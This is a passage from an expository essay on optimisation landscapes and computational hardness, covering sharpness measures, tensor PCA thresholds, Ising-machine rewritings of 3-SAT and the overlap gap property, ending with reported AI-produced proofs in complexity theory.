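Wang and colleagues also tested whether a barrier kept networks from reaching the right answer on a convection problem. Using β = 40 and 10,000 collocation points, they trained one network with the standard method and another with the augmented Lagrangian, then fitted a curve between them. The training energy stayed low along the curve, so both networks appeared to lie in the same basin. Yet their test errors were very different, and only the network trained with the augmented Lagrangian had learned the physics.

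The result covers one pair of networks, and its description is inconsistent, giving a training energy of about 10⁻⁴ for both ends but also a much lower energy for the second network than for the first. Still, one level path is enough to show that no barrier separated these two solutions. Wang and colleagues also found no support for two other explanations, that training jumped between basins unusually often or that it slowed down because the search had reached a wide, flat minimum.

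A search can fail in a very narrow valley even without a barrier. If the curvature is 10,000 across the valley and 1 along it, plain gradient descent has to keep its step size below 0.0002, so halving the distance to the lowest point takes about 3,500 steps. The trained convection networks had some eigenvalues, which measure curvature, above 1,000 and even 10,000, compared with about 10 for an image classifier. L-BFGS, the standard method in these experiments, estimates the curvature to avoid such delays. Wang and colleagues' results support an earlier explanation that L-BFGS often stops early because it cannot find an acceptable step.

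A noisy search may not follow a path between two minima even if the energy along it is nearly level. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that curvature rises along low-energy paths and falls only near the minima at their ends. Higher curvature makes the path narrower, and noise tends to push the search out of the narrow stretches, so the search stays near one minimum even though the energy barrier is negligible.

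### The same network can be sharp or flat

Sharpness also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. As in the tree tensor networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that such rescaling can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp. Under another definition they considered, which measures flatness by the volume of the low-energy region around a minimum, every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers is infinitely flat.

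The landscape (uv − 4)² shows the problem with two weights. At any solution the sharpness is 2(u² + v²).

| u | v | Product | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 128.5 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 4 | 320,000 |

All three settings represent the same answer, so we cannot use sharpness to predict how well that answer will work on new data. Sharpness does affect training, however. With a step of 0.05 times the slope, gradient descent settles at (2, 2), where the step limit is 0.125, but not at (8, 0.5), where it is 0.016. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* likewise argues that the ordinary Hessian governs the path of SGD even if it is a poor tool for studying generalisation.

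Adaptive sharpness removes this dependence by measuring changes relative to the size of each weight. In the example, if we multiply each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it refers to, the largest eigenvalue is 64 at all three settings. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts accuracy in modern networks. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. In several of the paper's experiments, sharper networks did better on images unlike those in the training set.

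Researchers found that sharpness mostly followed training settings such as the step size, and those settings could help or harm accuracy depending on the task. Researchers continue to propose corrected measures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses only the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures distance by changes in the network's predictions. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that no such measure will justify a general preference for flatness, because a more complex function may need a sharper minimum.

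Rescaling weights does not affect output similarity, but it can put a barrier on the straight line between two copies of one solution, such as the weight pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1). According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, symmetries of this kind and the freedom to reorder hidden nodes create the connected valleys. A flexible curve can follow such a valley. A straight line is more reasonable in the pruning study, where both networks start from the same weights.

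### Describing a network and predicting a better one

The charts differ in how useful they are for prediction. Wang and colleagues' regimes mainly describe results, since placing a network in one requires knowing its test error. Yang and colleagues' phases come closer to prediction, because researchers can measure connectivity and similarity with training data alone and then estimate which settings will do best on new data. But this requires training at least two networks for every setting, and a correlation across settings does not show that improving connectivity would improve accuracy.

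The pruning rule and the diagnostic tree give stronger evidence because both predicted which change to the settings would help. Most of the tests of these predictions used image classifiers and small photographs, so they give little evidence about whether the same thresholds would work for a large language model.

Kalra and colleagues made a related prediction for language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each step of further training on a new subject, such as mathematics, may raise a finished model's energy on the original data. They measured the largest step that avoids this, which shows whether the model stays in its original basin. Leaving the basin improved results on school mathematics problems, but staying in it was better for a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Mixing more of the original data into the new training let the model take larger steps without leaving the basin,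 so developers can use the measurement to choose the mixture.

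## Does a hard landscape mean that the problem itself is hard?

A hard landscape shows that a particular search method does poorly on a particular energy. The problem itself may still be easy, because another method, or the same method on a rewritten energy, may find the answer easily. It takes separate evidence to show that no fast method can find the answer, or that no method can because the data do not contain it.

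In the earlier examples, no method can recover the animal templates at a noise of exactly 0.5, while gradient descent fails on parity with clean labels but Gaussian elimination solves it. It is much harder to show that the data contain the answer but no fast method can extract it.

### Easy, hard and impossible phases

Statistical physicists divide learning problems with random data into three phases. In the impossible phase, the signal is too weak for any method to succeed, even with unlimited computing time. In the hard phase, an exhaustive search would succeed, but no known fast method does. In the easy phase, a fast method succeeds. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

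Suppose that any two of a million people are friends with probability ½, and someone secretly picks a group and makes all its members friends with one another, forming a clique. By chance, the largest clique among n people has about 2 log₂ n members, as Gamarnik (2025) explains in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*. That is about 40 here, so a much smaller hidden group does not stand out. A somewhat larger one does, but checking every set of 40 people would mean checking about 10¹⁹² sets. The known fast methods need a hidden group of around √n people, which is 1,000 here. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that decades of effort have produced no fast method for groups far below that size.

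These phases have similar names to the bi-clustering regimes but different meanings. In Pavlovskaia and colleagues' "impossible" and "hard" regimes, the prior was too strong or too weak, so a learner can often escape them by changing α while keeping the same data. Changing α cannot get a learner out of the physicists' impossible phase, and getting out of their hard phase takes a stronger signal or a new kind of algorithm.

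### A hidden list in a noisy tensor

The standard test case for these phases is tensor principal component analysis (tensor PCA), which is the earlier matrix-tensor model without the matrix. In the version that Das and Schramm (2026) study in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, the learner has to recover a list of N signs, each +1 or −1. The data are a table with one entry for every combination of k positions in the list, where k is at least 3. Each entry is

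ρ N^((1−k)/2) × (product of the k hidden signs) + noise

where ρ is the signal strength. With k = 3 and N = 10,000, the table has 10¹² entries. At ρ = 10, the signal in each entry is 0.001, and the noise is several hundred times larger.

A list with overlap m with the hidden list has energy −Nρmᵏ plus a random term from the noise, and the list with the lowest energy is the most likely one. The next table gives the signal strength that different methods need, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

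| Method | Signal needed | k = 3, N = 10,000 | k = 4, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | a constant | a constant | a constant |
| Spectral and sum-of-squares methods | N^((k−2)/4) | 10 | 100 |
| Plain local search from a random start | N^((k−2)/2) | 100 | 10,000 |

Exhaustive search is hopeless in practice, since 10,000 signs have about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible settings.

Spectral methods look for an eigenvalue that stands out from the noise. For k = 4, one of them rearranges the table into a square matrix with N² rows, one for each pair of positions. The hidden list contributes an eigenvalue of ρ√N, while the noise eigenvalues reach a size of order N. The signal therefore stands out when ρ exceeds about √N, which is 100 here.

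The sum-of-squares method replaces the search with a convex problem over a larger set of candidates, then rounds the solution to a valid guess. Hopkins, Shi and Steurer (2015), in *Tensor principal component analysis via sum-of-squares proofs*, used it for k = 3 and reduced the signal needed by a factor of about N^(1/4). They also showed that the same convex problem fails when the signal is only slightly weaker.

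Das and Schramm consider a local method, a noisy search that redraws one sign at a time and favours lower energy. The signal pushes the overlap m up at a rate proportional to ρm^(k−1), and the random redrawing pulls it back towards zero at a rate proportional to m. For k = 3, the overlap grows only if ρm is above about 1. A random guess starts with an overlap of about 0.01, so ρ has to be about 100.

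Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2018), in *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*, similarly attributed the failure of gradient descent and its noisy version, Langevin dynamics, to the weak curvature of the signal in the region where nearly all random starts lie. They proved that recovery below the local threshold takes an extremely long time from certain starts, but this is still a conjecture for uniformly random starts.

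The problem is therefore easy when k = 3 and the signal is between 10 and 100, although researchers expect plain descent to fail there. A map of this landscape would show a real obstacle that affects only descent.

### How averaging lets descent catch up

At a random guess with k = 3, N = 10,000 and ρ = 10, the signal in the slope for each sign is about a thousandth of the noise. But the signal is proportional to m², which is never negative, so it points towards the hidden list at every guess. The noise differs between guesses and mostly cancels when the slope is averaged over all possible guesses. This averaging improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of about N^((k−1)/4), which is 100 here.

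The signs of this averaged slope have an overlap m of about 0.1 with the hidden list, so about 55% of them are right. With ρ = 10, ρm is about 1, which is just large enough for the signal to dominate.

Nobody could compute the average by visiting all 2^N guesses, but Das and Schramm proved that a local search can estimate it. When k is odd, their method has three steps:

1. Run the noisy search at a very high temperature, where it wanders almost freely.
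2. Average its positions over time and take the sign of each coordinate.
3. Start a second, cooler search from the result.

At any moment, the hot search's position contains almost no information about the hidden list. Each sign has only a tiny bias, which shows up in the long-run average. When k is even, reversing every sign leaves the energy unchanged, so the average position is uninformative. In that case, the method averages products of pairs of coordinates and takes the top eigenvector of the resulting matrix.

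This brings local search down to the same threshold as the spectral methods, apart from a constant factor. Physicists had proposed a related method in 2020, averaging the gradient over many copies with the same overlap, and supported it with Kac–Rice calculations and simulations. Das and Schramm proved that their version works, but their bound on its running time is impractically large. For k = 3, the bound is about N⁹ operations, or 10³⁶ for 10,000 signs, while spectral methods need about N³, or 10¹². Das and Schramm believe that a better analysis would narrow this gap.

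Below the spectral threshold, more computing time helps only a little. A family of sum-of-squares methods with an adjustable degree D runs in time N^(O(D)) and needs a signal of about (N/D)^((k−2)/4). For k = 3, halving the required signal takes a D 16 times as large, which multiplies the exponent in the running-time bound by 16.

### Spare parameters can help

Changing how a model represents its answer changes the landscape, even though the data stay the same. *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (Ding, Gu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the unknown list of d numbers with a d × d matrix. The matrix has far more parameters than the answer requires, and its leading eigenvector gives the final estimate.

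The available information is the number of samples times the squared signal strength per sample. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, recovery is impossible when this quantity is below about 1,000, and is conjectured to be hard when it is between 1,000 and one million. Ordinary stochastic gradient methods need about d³, or one billion. With the spare parameters, a stochastic gradient method needs only about d², or one million, which matches the best fast methods known. When k is odd, it does slightly worse than those methods unless it first extracts some global information from the data.

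A short calculation suggests why the matrix helps. In the original version, the signal lowers the energy in proportion to m⁴, which gives a degenerate saddle. In the matrix version, the signal lowers it in proportion to the square of the overlap between the learner's matrix and the matrix that represents the answer, which gives a strict saddle. Ding and colleagues also start with more overlap. They begin at the identity matrix, whose overlap with the answer is 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000, while a matrix built from a random list typically has an overlap of 1/d, or 0.001.

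### Rewriting can also add barriers

Ising machines are special processors that search for low-energy settings of many interacting bits. Most can handle only interactions between two bits at a time, so users have to rewrite problems whose interactions involve three or more. *Energy landscapes of combinatorial optimization in Ising machines* (Dobrynin, Renaudineau and colleagues, 2024) maps how this rewriting affects 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that the choices satisfy a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". The energy is the number of violated clauses.

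Suppose one clause contributes the term x₁x₂x₃. A standard rewriting introduces a helper bit y to stand for x₁x₂, and replaces the term with

yx₃ + (3y − 2x₁y − 2x₂y + x₁x₂)

The part in brackets is zero when y equals x₁x₂ and positive otherwise, so the best solutions stay the same. But the rewriting can add an energy barrier. When x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 0, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 leaves the original term at 0. In the rewritten version, y also has to change from 0 to 1, and whichever bit changes first, the energy rises to 1 before it returns to 0.

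Dobrynin and colleagues mapped an instance with 50 variables and 218 clauses, using an extension of the reweighted random walk from the clustering maps. The original landscape had 148 clusters of stable states up to energy 7. They then rewrote the problem with a substitution that works better than the standard one, and let one helper bit adjust freely with each move. Even so, the new landscape had 1,377 clusters up to energy 5. In the original, 206 states at energy 1 led down to the solution, but only 18 still did after the rewriting.

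They also encoded factoring 55 as a 3-SAT problem with 68 variables. Its map has 998 clusters up to energy 4 and a single global minimum, and energy barriers are the main obstacle. Yet 55 is easy to factor by hand, as 5 × 11, though factoring large numbers may be hard.

Maps are more informative when the problem, the energy and the algorithm all stay the same. Simulated annealing needed about 3,400 steps to solve the easiest of three random instances with 50 variables, 35,000 for a harder one and 229,000 for the hardest. The easiest had 1,654 solutions and the others only two each. Between the two harder instances, the solving time grew more than sixfold, but the number of clusters rose only from 148 to 156. Most barriers had the smallest possible height, so the main difficulty was finding the right path down to a solution.

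### The overlap gap property

An argument for the hardness of a problem needs a feature of the landscape that defeats many algorithms at once. The best-known candidate is the overlap gap property, which *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) traces to studies of random satisfiability problems. A problem has this property if any two nearly optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, with no pairs at distances in between. For some distances ν₁ < ν₂, every two solutions σ and τ above a certain quality satisfy

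distance(σ, τ) ≤ ν₁ or distance(σ, τ) ≥ ν₂

An energy landscape map does not show this property, because the tree leaves out distances. When Dobrynin and colleagues measured the distances between low-lying minima in the factoring problem, they found no sign of a gap, despite the barriers.

Gamarnik explains the consequences with independent sets, which are groups of people in which no two know each other. In a large random network where people know d others on average, the largest such group includes about 2 log(d)/d of all the people when d is large. The known fast algorithms find groups about half that size.

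Suppose an algorithm could reliably find much larger groups and is stable, meaning that a small change to the network changes its answer only slightly. We run it on one network, then redraw the links one at a time until the whole network is new, running it again after each change. The distance between the first answer and the current one starts at zero and must end above ν₂, because groups this large in two unrelated networks are far apart. If the gap exists throughout the sequence, the distance can never lie between ν₁ and ν₂, so it must jump across that range in a single step. A stable algorithm's answer cannot change that much in one step, so a stable algorithm cannot reliably find such large groups.

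The first version of this argument ruled out only groups larger than about 85% of the maximum. Later versions compare more than two solutions and lower the limit to half the maximum, which is the largest size the known algorithms reach. They cover many stable methods, including algorithms that use only each person's neighbourhood, approximate message passing and polynomials of low degree in the data. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020) also applies the property to Langevin dynamics and Boolean circuits.

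Separate clusters of solutions do not by themselves show that a problem is hard. In a model called the symmetric binary perceptron, the solutions are clustered no matter how few constraints there are, but fast algorithms still find some of them when there are few enough constraints.

### Easy problems with an overlap gap

Random systems of parity equations have an overlap gap, but Gaussian elimination still solves them. Gaussian elimination is unstable, since changing one equation can change the whole solution. Researchers mostly dismissed this exception because of its special algebra, until *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) showed that a more ordinary problem, finding the shortest path between two points in a random network, is also an exception.

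If two nearly shortest paths shared half their links, they would have to separate and rejoin, forming a short loop near one of the end points. Such loops are rare in a random network, so nearly shortest paths are usually either identical or almost completely different. This is an overlap gap, but standard algorithms still find shortest paths quickly.

Even a polynomial whose degree is slightly below log n finds the shortest path with probability approaching 1. This is consistent with the theorems, which ruled out only algorithms that almost never fail. For polynomials of a fixed degree D, Li and Schramm's bound guarantees a failure rate of only about 2^(−O(D)), which most users would accept.

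Work that appeared two months later partly answered this concern. It showed that an overlap gap can rule out low-degree polynomials that succeed even moderately often, provided the gap is present in nearly every random instance. The result applies to finding large independent sets and cliques. In the shortest-path problem, too many instances lack the gap, so the result does not rule out the polynomials that succeed there.

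### Landscapes as evidence of hardness

Landscape arguments are useful because standard complexity theory gives little guidance about random problems. For arbitrary networks, no fast algorithm can find a clique anywhere near the size of the largest one unless P = NP. For random networks, nobody has derived a comparable result from the assumption that P ≠ NP, although no fast algorithm has beaten half the maximum clique size in almost 50 years. In several problems, including independent sets, random satisfiability and spin glasses, the overlap gap property appears where algorithms get stuck. Gamarnik thinks the same limits quite possibly apply to all fast algorithms for such problems, but a proof is out of reach.

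Li and Schramm warn against treating this pattern as a general rule. They argue that stable algorithms are a poor choice when a little noise completely changes the best solutions, so the failure of stable algorithms may not be good evidence that other methods will fail. They suggest trying to prove that unstable algorithms, such as linear programming, fail too.

One argument for the overlap gap is that it is harder to remove than a barrier. Adding helper bits to a satisfiability problem creates barriers but leaves the original solutions and the distances between them unchanged. The known easy problems with the gap are also unusual. Parity can be solved with algebra, and the shortest-path problem has few nearly optimal solutions, each of which must form an unbroken path. This argument is incomplete because nobody knows which of these features makes the problem easy. Li and Schramm propose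 checking which of the easy problems in algorithms textbooks have the gap.

Tensor PCA suggests that a better test is whether unrelated methods fail at the same point. Only local methods failed at the higher threshold, and both averaging and spare parameters have since overcome it. Sum-of-squares methods, low-degree polynomials and statistical queries all fail at the lower threshold. No fast method is yet known to work below it, and Das and Schramm cite proofs that one would also solve other problems believed to be hard. In October 2026 they still described the gap between fast methods and exhaustive search as an open conjecture.

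Such conjectures can be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only with more than 10^10,000 variables, so it does not help with the instances that Dobrynin and colleagues mapped.

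Other AI proofs have confirmed that some problems are hard. One established the Unique Games Conjecture, so for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard convex relaxation (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In November, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), models from both companies proved that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant.

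These results concern worst cases, so they do not settle whether typical random instances are hard. The evidence that small hidden cliques are hard to find is still that particular kinds of algorithm fail to find them. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) likewise relies on a conjecture about low-degree polynomials to conclude that no fast test can detect several hidden cliques when the signal is too weak.
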